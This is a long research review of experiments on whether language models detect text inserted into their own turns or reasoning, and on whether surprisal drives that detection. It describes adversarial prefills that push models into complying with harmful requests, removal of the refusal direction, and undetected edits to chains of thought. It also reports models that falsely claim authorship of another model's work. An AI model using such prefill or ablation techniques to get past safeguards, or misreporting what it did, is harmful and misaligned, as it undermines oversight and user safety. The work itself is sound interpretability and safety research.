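The claims correlated even more strongly with the distance between each character's hidden states and the Assistant's (−0.88). This distance had a correlation of 0.66 with the entropy gap. Together with the correlation between the claims and the gap, these figures imply that the gap would still have a correlation of about −0.64 with the claims among characters at the same distance. So the gap is probably not just another measure of distance.

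The same formula worked when characters similar to the Assistant, such as the professor, judged the texts, but failed for distinctive ones, such as the pirate and the dragon. A better guide for these was how much more uncertain the Assistant was than the judging character $e$ about the same text by author $g$:

$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g)$$

The pirate, for example, tends to claim text that is easier to predict for the pirate than for the Assistant, regardless of who wrote it. Under a rule like this, one character can claim another's text much more readily than the reverse. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30.

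G. also tried the other characters as the reference in place of the Assistant. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but it ranked only 15th to 22nd out of 23 for characters similar to itself. G. then used the best formula for each type of character to predict the claims of an evaluator left out of the analysis. The predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the evaluator's actual claims, which is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

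### Predictable text that the model disowns

Before the persona experiment, G. tested the Assistant on about 30 texts of each of several kinds. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 at sampling temperatures up to 1. Three other results show how closely its claims follow predictability:

- **Famous passages.** Despite the very low entropy mentioned earlier, the model gave a probability near zero to having written texts such as the Declaration of Independence.
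- **Summaries by the base version.** The model claimed these about as confidently as its own.
- **Its own text at very high temperatures.** At temperatures of 2.5 and above, its confidence in having written the text collapsed.

The high-temperature result fits the idea that models claim text they find predictable, although high-temperature text is probably so garbled that the model could reject it for other reasons. The result for the base version's summaries may also fit, because in Llama-3-8B the base and chat versions' texts had similar perplexities under the chat version, so predictability would not have separated them. In both cases, the model seems to be judging whether it would write the text rather than whether it did.

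The model can presumably identify who wrote the famous passages, and this outweighs their low entropy. G. found that Llama could also recognise famous human authors from a few snippets, and that this ability seemed to share features with self-recognition, including the layers where the answer appeared.

Surprise could still contribute to these denials. The Declaration is easy to predict once it has started, but an assistant asked to summarise a news article would be very unlikely to start reciting it. Most of the surprise would then be in the first few tokens, and averaging entropy over the whole passage would hide it.

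### Is the model comparing likelihoods?

G. suggests that the model approximates the likelihood-ratio test described earlier, comparing a text's probability under its current persona with its probability under another. Entropy can't show this directly, because a likelihood ratio depends on the surprisal of the tokens that actually appear. Suppose a character reverses the Assistant's preferences in the tea example, giving "bread" a probability of 0.70, "cocoa" 0.20, and "coffee" and "tea" 0.05 each. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.87 nats, so the entropy gap is zero. But the character's choices would have an average surprisal of 2.79 nats under the Assistant's distribution, so each word would provide an average of 1.92 nats of evidence that the character wrote it.

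In real text, the two measures probably tend to rise together, because surprising tokens make Llama less certain about what comes next. G. calculated likelihood ratios and found that they had a correlation of 0.73 with each character's distance from the Assistant. But the paper gives no correlation between these ratios and the claims. The published figures are consistent with any correlation from −0.32 (weak) to −0.97 (almost perfect).

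The proposed explanation also doesn't easily account for both main results. G. suggests that distinctive characters seem to compare themselves with the Assistant because the model can only evaluate a text as its current persona or as the Assistant, since the prompt contains no information about who else might have written it. But when the Assistant is the judge, the entropy gap compares it with the actual author, who isn't identified in the prompt either. The gap may therefore be a researcher's measure of how distinctive the text is, rather than something the model calculates. G. also tried the base model as the Assistant's point of comparison, but it did poorly. G. calls the explanation speculative and didn't identify a circuit that would implement it.

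G. also measured surprise directly, using a probe to read a running average of past surprisal from the hidden states for 100 texts, some by Llama and some by people. The strongest correlation between this average and the claims was about 0.58 in magnitude. That is moderate, but any feature that differs between Llama's writing and people's would produce some correlation in this mix of texts.

Style is an even simpler explanation for the persona results, since anyone could tell that a summary in pirate slang didn't come from an ordinary assistant. As with probes, a second model would be a useful control. If entropy gaps calculated from Qwen's predictions on the same summaries and prompts matched Llama's claims as well as Llama's own gaps did, there would be no reason to think Llama was using its own uncertainty.

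## Tests with text inserted into the assistant's turn

When someone else's text is inserted into a model's turn, the model has to continue from it as well as judge it. Some Claude models can tell that they didn't write the text, though usually only when asked, and most other models do badly. Style, content and formatting could explain nearly all of the successes. Inserted text that differs in these ways also tends to be surprising to the model, so surprisal might contribute, but the experiments don't separate it from the other cues.

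### Noticing an insertion and resisting it

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* used trivial questions such as "Tea or coffee?", so that models would have no ethical reason to object to the inserted text. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions with the help of GPT-5. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that the model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice. The text went into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

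In the main tests, the model had written this text itself when the researchers asked it to argue for one side. The text was still off-policy where it appeared, like the opening about haggis in G. and Lindsey's example.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether any of its text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of inserted and genuine texts that the model labelled correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. When the text argued against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55% to 68%, depending on where the text was. It never labelled genuine text "not me", so at 68% it caught about 35% of the insertions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 caught almost none.

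Opus did much better with more help, detecting 95% of the insertions in its reasoning under the most effective prompting. For earlier replies, its balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% when it could reason first or when the question listed signs to look for. It did worse when the researchers asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning that someone might have inserted text. Opus can therefore work out more than its one-word answers show. But a model that reasons about a transcript can examine it as any other reader would, so the improvement doesn't show that Opus can consult its own surprise.

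The researchers also recorded resistance, meaning whether the model's final answer went against the inserted text. Across models and conditions, resistance had almost no correlation with detection (r = 0.08). The table shows how often Opus showed only resistance or only detection when the text opposed its usual choice.

| Place of insertion | Disowned the text but followed it | Accepted the text but resisted it |
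|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

In one trial, the inserted opening praised weekends in the city. Opus finished the sentence, then described the appeal of the countryside and chose it. When the researchers asked, it said it had written everything. A model can return to its own answer like this just by reconsidering the question, without detecting that someone else wrote the opening. Conversely, a model may follow an opening to keep its answer coherent, and identify the wording as odd only when asked about it.

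The researchers also tested 331 more serious questions, about ethics and about whether the model would endorse statements such as wanting more power. Opus resisted 87% of the opposing insertions in its reasoning, compared with 49% for trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell from 67% to 53%. It tended to blame the question or treat the inserted argument as its own mistake. After one inserted reply condemned waking a niece for school, Opus said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". Resistance is therefore poor evidence that a model has recognised an insertion, and even weaker evidence that it was surprised by one.

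### Style, stance and format

To find out what leads a model to disown inserted text, the researchers had other models rewrite the text in their own words while keeping its argument. They compared the effect of this restyling with that of arguing against the model's usual choice. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied the odds that the model would disown the text. For example, if a model disowned 10% of texts, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to about 34%.

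| Model | Another model's wording | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Resistance followed a very different pattern. An opposing argument multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 across the eight models, while restyling had little consistent effect.

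The Claude results are consistent with a model adding up its surprise. To use invented numbers, replacing "tea" with "coffee" might add 4 nats at a single word, while rewording a 100-token passage might add 0.2 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. Total surprisal could therefore depend more on style than on stance. But a model that had only learned what Claude sounds like would behave the same way. Gemini's insensitivity to wording suggests that it either found the new wording unsurprising or didn't use its surprise.

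Another test varied how firm the model's preference was. An argument for coffee should surprise a model more if it nearly always chooses tea than if it often wavers. Opus resisted the argument far more when its preference was firm, but it disowned the text about equally often in both cases. Surprise at the choice itself therefore doesn't seem to much affect whether Opus disowns the text.

Detection fell sharply when the researchers gave each model five of its own genuine replies to imitate while writing the text to be inserted. Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier replies. Sonnet's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Much of the original success must have come from features that a few examples could remove. The imitations were probably less surprising as well as closer in style, so the models could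 have been relying on either surprise or style.

The results for the most extreme restyling are harder to explain by surprise alone. The researchers rewrote the inserted text as pirate talk, in capital letters with many exclamation marks, or in cutesy internet speech full of "uwu" and invented stutters. Opus disowned around 90% of the text in all three styles. Gemma 3 27B disowned 96% of the internet speech and 33% of the pirate talk, but only 1% of the text in capitals, which should also be very surprising, at least until the model adapts to it. DeepSeek V3 accepted nearly everything, including 92% of the internet speech. Either some bizarre styles surprise these models much less than others, or surprise isn't enough to make them disown a text. The researchers caution that such styles may also lead a model to role-play.

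When Opus explained why it had disowned a text, its reasons depended on where the text was inserted. For inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual structure. Outside researchers can't write into Claude's private reasoning, so the experiment used a visible reasoning block, which Opus rarely produces for casual questions. The format may therefore explain much of the 95% detection rate. For inserted openings, 77% of explanations mentioned the voice, and 57% mentioned claims to experiences or preferences that Opus said it didn't have, such as enjoying a snack. For inserted earlier replies, half mentioned a contradiction with its later answer. These explanations may not be the real causes of its verdicts, but they show how much evidence Opus could have used without any measure of surprise.

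### Long transcripts and controlled conversations

AI agents produce long transcripts, which contain many more clues about who wrote them. In the same paper, researchers showed models transcripts in which earlier assistant turns contained serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. The researchers had no genuine transcripts of this kind for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the model recognized that it hadn't written these turns or would disown any misconduct.

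They also tested harmless transcripts that either the same model or another one had produced. When asked the simplest question about insertion, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming tasks but only 52% on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 did better on chats (74%) than on programming (41%). This reversal would be odd if both models relied on a general measure of surprise.

One misleading clue to who had written a transcript was whether the work in it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had. Gemini claimed a successful solution that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead denied writing nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

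The hidden formatting tags described earlier were another clue. Removing them shifted Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on programming tasks. The tags contained long strings of encoded characters, which would have very high surprisal for any model, but Opus could also read them and conclude that it doesn't write such strings.

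To compare models on the same material, the researchers took 198 conversations from public collections and either left one assistant turn unchanged or replaced it with text from another source. Fourteen models rated how likely it was that the turn had been replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 (0.76) and Opus 4.5 (0.75). It made little difference which of six models had written the replacement.

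None of the 14 models had written the original conversations, so this test measured whether a turn fitted the rest of the conversation, not whether a model recognised its own work. In one conversation, the original replies were short and casual, and GPT-4o-mini had written the replacement, a tidy list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an 85% chance that this turn had been replaced, while GPT-4o-mini gave 10%. A modern chatbot might well find the tidy list more predictable than the genuine replies around it, so relying on surprise could mislead it. This could explain why GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored below chance, with AUCs of 0.34 to 0.43, although a preference for polished answers would have the same effect.

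If the researchers didn't ask about tampering and only asked for the conversation to continue, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned it. In one exception, the inserted turns had the assistant boasting about fraud, and Opus 4.5 objected that these were "not things I would actually say". More often, models carried on even after an obvious mistake, such as an irrelevant passage about a software tool in a conversation about Holocaust denial.

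### Harmful openings and refusal

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied inserted text that leads models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. After each reply, they asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident, the same question as in Lindsey's "bread" experiment.

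Where the insertion changed whether the reply was safe, models claimed on average that they had meant 25.3% of the altered replies. This figure needs a comparison, because some models rarely claim anything. For the same requests without an insertion, the average works out at 48%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used the difference between the two rates, which they call the recognition gap:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{ordinary reply}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{altered reply})$$

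Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, claiming to have meant 87% of ordinary replies and 13% of altered ones. Gemma-3-4B claimed to have meant altered replies more often than ordinary ones. The inserted text was only the opening of each altered reply, and the model wrote most of the reply, so a claim to have meant it was not entirely wrong.

The answers depended heavily on which question the model was asked. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, Qwen3-14B almost always said no, and its gap disappeared. Training didn't produce a general ability either. One training method raised Llama-3.1-8B's gap on the original question from 21 to 67 percentage points, measured on a separate set of requests, but reduced its gap on the tampering question from 13 points to zero. If training had taught Llama to use a signal of surprise, it should have helped with both questions.

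When models disowned a reply, they often talked about safety. Llama models most often cited their policies, and Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety protocols. Qwen models mostly just denied having intended the reply. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that recognition depended on the mechanism that makes models refuse. Earlier research had found a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this direction makes models much less likely to refuse.

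Removing this direction from six models nearly erased their recognition gaps. The table gives the results in percentage points for the five models that Nguyen and colleagues also tested with random directions and with harmless insertions. It covers all the requests, so its gaps are smaller than those above.

| Model | Harmful opening | After removing the refusal direction | After removing a random direction | Harmless, off-topic opening |
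|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 34.2 |

Removing a random direction also shrank the gap in four of the five models, and in Qwen3-14B it shrank the gap as much as removing the refusal direction did. A random direction should carry very little of any particular signal, so these results are a reason for caution about refusal's role. The models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the edits hadn't damaged them broadly, but the gap may simply be easy to disrupt. The evidence that refusal plays a specific role is clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where removing random directions didn't shrink the gap at all.

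Even a perfectly specific effect wouldn't rule out surprise as the explanation. A model that normally refuses should assign a low probability to a compliant opening. Removing the refusal direction makes compliance more likely, so the same opening should be less surprising. The gap should therefore shrink whether the model was reacting to harm or to an unlikely reply.

### A harmless opening on the wrong topic

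The last column of the table comes closer to testing surprise without harmful content. Nguyen and colleagues took a model's own answers to harmless questions, on subjects such as photosynthesis and the printing press, and inserted one of these answers at the start of its reply to a harmful request. They cut each answer to the length of the harmful opening it replaced. The inserted text was harmless and in the model's own style, but the model would have been very unlikely to begin its reply that way.

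The two Qwen models claimed these replies as often as their ordinary ones. Qwen3-14B claimed 84% of each, but only 42% of replies with a harmful opening. So an opening that was almost certainly surprising wasn't enough to make Qwen call its reply an accident, at least when answering this question. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably conclude that Qwen's verdicts depend on whether the opening is harmful.

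Gemma-3-27B did the opposite. It claimed to have written 14% of the replies with an off-topic opening, 35% of those with a harmful one, and 49% of its ordinary replies. Relying on surprise would produce this pattern, but the model could also have rejected an answer about photosynthesis because it didn't fit the request. Llama-3.1-8B was in between. Its gap between ordinary replies and those with off-topic openings was about half as large as its gap for harmful openings.

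The comparison has other weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues matched the length of the openings but not their surprisal. They had screened out harmful openings that the model found very improbable, so the off-topic ones were probably more surprising than the harmful ones. Each model also wrote the rest of its reply, which could have stayed on photosynthesis, returned to the request or refused it. The word "that" in the question "Did you mean to say that?" could therefore refer to different things.

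### Altered reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they have more text in which to notice a change. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. They altered half of the chains and warned the models that this might have happened. Without the warning, the models detected changes no better than chance.

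Even with it, accuracy was usually only slightly above 50%, and often not significantly so. This was true when Napa and colleagues replaced the whole chain with another model's reasoning about the same problem. If the tested model used surprisal, this should have been one of the easier changes to detect, because a different model's wording would probably add a little surprise at every step. Deleting the second half of the chain also went largely unnoticed, although surprisal would help less there, since the tested model had written every remaining token.

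When told that the reasoning contained a single irrelevant step, models chose the right step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, compared with only a few percent for a paraphrased or missing step. In a related test that asked only whether reasoning had been altered, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous one. The models seem to notice steps that are obviously off topic, as a careful reader would. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, so Napa and colleagues argue that the models rely on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning.

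An earlier, informal study by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) had similar results. According to Napa and colleagues, it found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. An edit's meaning could do either of these even if its individual words were not especially surprising.

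A model that notices a conflict doesn't always suspect an insertion, so it could register surprise and still attribute it to the wrong cause. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes experiments that gave models a false belief about what the user had asked for. When a warning made the models notice two conflicting topics, they often still wrote about the false one, and some explained the conflict by deciding that the user had changed their mind.

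Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models because their interfaces don't let users edit the models' reasoning. The newest Claude and GPT models tested in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. More recent models may do considerably better, since Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 can tell from style alone which developer's model wrote a text.

### How to isolate surprisal

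Neither *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* nor Napa and colleagues' study reports the surprisal of the inserted text or matches it between conditions. Nguyen and colleagues used the models' probabilities to screen their harmful openings, but don't report whether models disowned the less likely ones more often. G. and Lindsey measured entropy in their test of inserted openings, in which Llama-3.1-70B answered a question and then judged whether researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They told it to look for a change of style and for phrasing it wouldn't naturally use, so it had good reason to rely on cues other than surprise.

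This is difficult to test partly because the four models that detected insertions above chance in the preference tests, three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash, don't have public weights. Outside researchers therefore can't calculate exactly how surprising each inserted text was to the model. The open models in those tests detected almost no insertions. An experiment would need either a developer's cooperation or an open model that can detect insertions.

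The researchers could then collect passages on the same topics, with similar lengths, opinions and styles, but with different surprisals for the tested model. For each passage, they would also calculate the surprisal under a nearly identical model and have a separate reader rate its style and relevance. They could fit the results with

$$\log \frac{P(\text{disown})}{P(\text{accept})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{\text{own}} + \beta_2 E_{\text{other}} + \beta_3 R$$

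where $E_{\text{own}}$ and $E_{\text{other}}$ are the average excess surprisal under the two models and $R$ is the reader's rating of how out of place the passage seems. If $\beta_1$ is clearly positive, the tested model's verdicts follow its own surprise more closely than the other model's surprise or the visible oddness of the text can explain. The first few tokens would need a separate analysis, since models soon adapt to an unfamiliar style.

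The passages should include some that the model sampled itself in exactly that context. By chance, some of these will be unusually surprising. A model that relies on surprise to recognize its own writing should mislabel these surprising passages as inserted more often than its other replies. It should also mislabel inserted passages as its own when they happen to be as predictable as its own writing.

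## Interventions on the judgement "I did not write that"

Inserting different texts into a model's turn changes style and relevance along with surprisal, which makes the effect of surprisal hard to isolate. Lindsey and, in a separate study, G. and Lindsey kept the text fixed and altered the model's internal activity. In both studies, this changed the model's judgement of whether it had written the same words. The judgement therefore depends partly on what the model stored while reading the prompt. Neither study shows that it depends on a measure of surprise, and the one direct test found no sign that it does.

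### Injecting the word's concept beforehand

In the "bread" experiment, Lindsey asked Claude what word a sentence brought to mind, inserted an unrelated answer, and asked whether Claude had meant it. To decide, Claude could have worked out from scratch what it would have said, looked up its earlier prediction, or used partly processed information from the sentence.

To test whether Claude uses its earlier activity, Lindsey tried to make that activity look as though the model had been about to say the inserted word. For "bread", Lindsey took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations before answering the same request about 100 other words. Lindsey added the resulting vector at one layer, only to the tokens of the sentence, and left the visible text unchanged.

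The test used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Lindsey compared how often Claude called the inserted word an accident under three conditions: no injection, injection of the matching word's vector, and injection of a random other word's vector. Injecting the matching vector made Claude Opus 4.1 call the word an accident less often. Injecting it later, at the tokens of the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect.

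The injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. It was ineffective about two thirds of the way up, where Lindsey's other injection experiments had worked best.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions of the Claude models, although many of the others showed some effect. Each model's figure is its best result across all the layers and five injection strengths, so some of the smaller reductions may be due to chance. The result for Opus 4.1 is more convincing because the effective settings fell within a particular range of layers.

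Claude also invented reasons for having said the word. In the "bread" example, it said it had meant the word, gave a strange explanation, and then took the claim back. Lindsey still counted this response as accepting the word.

### A restored intention or a biased report?

An injection could change Claude's answer without restoring anything like a remembered intention. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* makes the general point that an intervention may alter both an internal state and the model's report of it, so the report is accurate even though it doesn't depend on the state.

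The simplest worry is that injections push models towards certain answers whatever the question. In an informal comparison of open models, *Introspection or entropy* found that injections shifted answers to introspective questions and unrelated factual questions by about the same amount on average. Results varied widely by model, and introspective answers shifted much more than factual ones in Qwen-1.7B but much less in Qwen-32B. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that models' reports of injected changes were narrow and depended on the prompt.

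Lindsey's controls are fairly good evidence against this version. If the vector gave the model a general push towards "I meant to say that", the effect should also appear when the vector is for a random word or when Lindsey adds it during the question, but it appeared in neither case.

The injection may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, which is harder to rule out. If Claude's stored representation of the sentence now suggests bread, Claude could accept "bread" as a reasonable answer without consulting any record of what it had planned to say. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy out the sentence correctly. This shows that the words were intact, but a model could pass this test even if its representation of the topic had changed.

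The injection should also have made "bread" less surprising. If the word's probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.3, for example, its surprisal would fall from 9.2 to 1.2 nats. The experiment therefore comes close to the test proposed at the start, which was to change a model's surprise without changing the text. However, the injection also changes the apparent topic and the planned answer.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that the word's final probability didn't determine whether Claude accepted it as its own. Lindsey made the same request and injected vectors on the sentence in the same way, but let Claude answer freely. Opus 4.1 often named the injected concept or something related. It was best at doing this while also copying the sentence correctly when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Injecting there must have made the matching word a more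 likely answer, yet when Lindsey inserted that word, an injection at the same layer didn't make Claude accept it.

This makes sense if Claude makes the comparison in the middle layers. An injection changes keys and values only in the layers above it, so it would not affect attention heads below the two-thirds point, though it could still affect the final prediction. The comparison would then use an unfinished version of the prediction, as we would expect from the transformer's design. But Lindsey also took each vector from the layer where it was injected, so vectors from different layers may have carried different information about the word.

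Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads" might make the comparison by checking the word in Claude's turn against the word Claude was going to say. Lindsey didn't identify these heads in Claude, so the experiment shows that earlier activity influences the judgement, but not how it does so.

### Settling on a topic before answering

G. and Lindsey studied longer answers in Llama-3.1-70B. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with an open request and a specific one. For example, they paired "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" with "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The other pairs covered subjects such as sports, philosophers and inventions.

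G. and Lindsey first sampled 50 answers to each open request from the base and instruct models. In all eight subjects, the instruct model's most common topic came up more often than the base model's, and the instruct model named fewer topics. They conclude that the instruct model commits to a topic before writing its first token.

The samples alone don't show when the model chooses a food. It could strongly favor one food but choose it only when the answer has to name one. Either way, an inserted opening about haggis would usually conflict with what the model would have written.

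To create that conflict, G. and Lindsey began the reply to each request with a few tokens from the model's answer to the specific one, such as "Haggis is". They measured average entropy over tokens 6 to 300 of the reply. In all eight subjects, the instruct model's entropy was higher after the open request, where those tokens were off-policy, than after the specific one. The pattern was reversed in the base model.

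The reversal helps rule out the idea that open requests just leave more to say, because that should have raised entropy in the base model too. G. and Lindsey suggest that "Haggis is" narrows the base model's many options but contradicts a choice the instruct model has already made.

This fits the earlier finding that surprise raises entropy, but a conflict lasting hundreds of tokens could affect entropy in other ways. "Haggis is" is an abrupt reply to a request to think of a food, so the instruct model may have been reacting partly to the form of the answer. Testing an equally abrupt opening about the model's favourite food would separate the effect of the form from the effect of the food.

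### Replacing the stored prompt

G. and Lindsey then tested whether the instruct model uses the stored prompt when it reports an insertion. They told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. It had to answer the request, analyse its answer for signs of insertion, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

The intervention works as follows for the food prompts:

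1. The model reads "Think of a food" and has an answer in its turn, either one it chose freely or one that begins with the inserted words "Haggis is".
2. In a separate run, the model reads "Describe haggis". The two requests have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up.
3. The researchers replace the keys and values stored for the first request with those from the second. They leave the stored states of the answer alone.
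4. The model continues, and the researchers check its verdict. Its later tokens now read the stored version of "Describe haggis" when they attend to the request.

The same replacement can push the verdict in either direction:

| Answer in the model's turn | Usual verdict | Verdict after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A food the model chose freely | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| An answer with the inserted opening "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

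With freely chosen answers, G. and Lindsey produced a false report of an insertion in all eight subjects, but they tried several starting times for the replacement and counted a subject if any one of them worked. Replacing the prompt from the first token worked in only five subjects. This conflicts with the claim in one of the paper's captions that any starting time within the range gives the same result.

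The test with inserted openings used the five subjects where the model reliably detected the insertion: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Before the replacement, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. After it, the probability was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four subjects.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. By then, the model had already processed "Haggis is" after the original request. If it had stored a record of how surprising those words were, that record was still in the cache, but the verdict changed. In this task, the model seems to make the comparison when it needs a verdict instead of relying on a record it stored earlier.

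Lindsey's experiment can't show whether the injection changed how Claude processed "bread" when the word first appeared or what Claude found when it looked back later, because the injection came before the word. Replacing the stored sentence after "bread" would show which of these matters in Claude.

### A plan or a request

G. and Lindsey describe the stored prompt as containing the model's intent, which the model compares with what it wrote. A simpler possibility is that the model reports an insertion because its answer doesn't fit the request, without consulting a plan. "Describe haggis" names the topic, so the replacement also changes what the user appears to have asked for. Any reader can see that a reply about pizza doesn't answer a request about haggis.

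This explanation fits the false reports well. It also explains why the replacement makes an inserted opening acceptable, since "Haggis is" is a natural reply to "Describe haggis". It doesn't explain why the model detected the insertion to begin with, because haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. The model may have compared haggis with the food it would have chosen, or judged the opening too abrupt, since its instructions told it to look for unnatural phrasing.

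Singh and colleagues raise a similar objection to a study in which injecting a vector for a fact changed a model's report of its own beliefs. The injection shows that the representation affects the report. But the injection could have altered an ordinary calculation about the fact, and the model could have based its report on that calculation without introspective access to its beliefs.

A better replacement would come from a prompt that doesn't mention haggis but leads the model to choose it. Researchers could look for two open-ended requests of the same length, one that usually leads to haggis and one that usually leads to pizza. If swapping their stored versions still changed the model's judgement, the model would have to be using something closer to a plan.

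The written analysis also makes the result harder to interpret, because the model writes it after the replacement and before the verdict. The replacement may change the analysis, which the model then reads when giving its verdict. In one published example, the model wrote that an opening seemed more poetic than its usual tone, then concluded that the opening was prefilled. To meet Lindsey's requirement that a report not depend on text the model can reread, the experiment would have to ask for an immediate verdict with no analysis.

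### Testing the surprise and entropy directions

A late comparison could still use the directions that G. and Lindsey had found for surprise and entropy by sorting hidden states into bins. To test this, they split the effect of the replacement into two parts. At each layer, let $a$ be the output of attention with the original stored prompt and $a'$ the output with the replacement. If $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the surprise and entropy directions, then

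$$a' - a = P(a' - a) + (I - P)(a' - a)$$

The first term on the right is the change along those directions, and the second is the rest of the change. When G. and Lindsey added back only the surprise and entropy part, the verdict stayed as it was before the replacement, but adding back only the remainder changed it as much as the full replacement had.

So the information from the prompt that changes this verdict does not travel along the surprise and entropy directions that G. and Lindsey found. They conclude that the explicit verdict uses a different mechanism from the one that makes Llama less certain after a surprising token. They think this could reconcile two earlier findings, that models prefer text they find predictable and that perplexity is a poor predictor of which texts Llama-3-8B claims to have written.

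The result is good evidence against a simple account in which Llama reads a stored surprise signal and reports an insertion when the signal is high, but it does not rule out several other possibilities.

First, the surprise and entropy part of the change may have been very small. Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions. The researchers used 16 sets of centroids with 20 bins each, which could span at most 320 dimensions, or about 4%. For almost any change, adding back or removing such a small part might make no difference. It would help to know how large this part was, and whether it changed the model's entropy without changing the verdict.

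The test also covers only what attention brings in from the prompt. Suppose attention retrieves "the topic should be haggis" and a later MLP detects that the answer is about pizza. The MLP could then write the mismatch into the surprise directions, and the verdict could depend on it. The experiment would not block this step. Researchers could block it by making the full replacement while holding the surprise and entropy part of the hidden states at its original value in every layer. If the verdict still changed, it would not need those directions.

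Llama might also represent surprise at a whole topic differently from surprise at a single token. The directions came from sorting tokens, but the verdict seems to depend on whether an answer's subject fits the prompt. A model that judged how likely it was to write about haggis would be using a kind of surprise, even if those directions weren't involved.

Other tasks may also work differently. Steering along an entropy direction did change Llama's answers in G.'s persona study, where the choice of topic was a much less useful clue.

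### Inference or direct access

A model that correctly reports a change to its activations may have direct access to the altered state, or it may only have inferred that someone interfered because the prompt seemed odd. Lederman and Mahowald tried to distinguish these two explanations in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* by comparing questions about the model itself with questions about another model.

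Researchers injected vectors for 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and asked each model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer, Qwen said yes in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model said yes in the trials without an injection. They then showed each model a transcript of the same conversation with a different model and asked whether the other model had received an injection. The tested model had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it said yes about as often as it had when asked about itself.

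At some early layers, the models said yes much more often about themselves than about another model. Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence of direct access in a previous version of the paper, but have since lost confidence in that reading because the question about another model used a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, its detection rate at those layers fell to about the same level as its rate for another model. When they used a short prompt about another model, Qwen's rate of false reports rose sharply, though it often stayed below the rate for itself. Some evidence for direct access remains, but it depends heavily on the wording.

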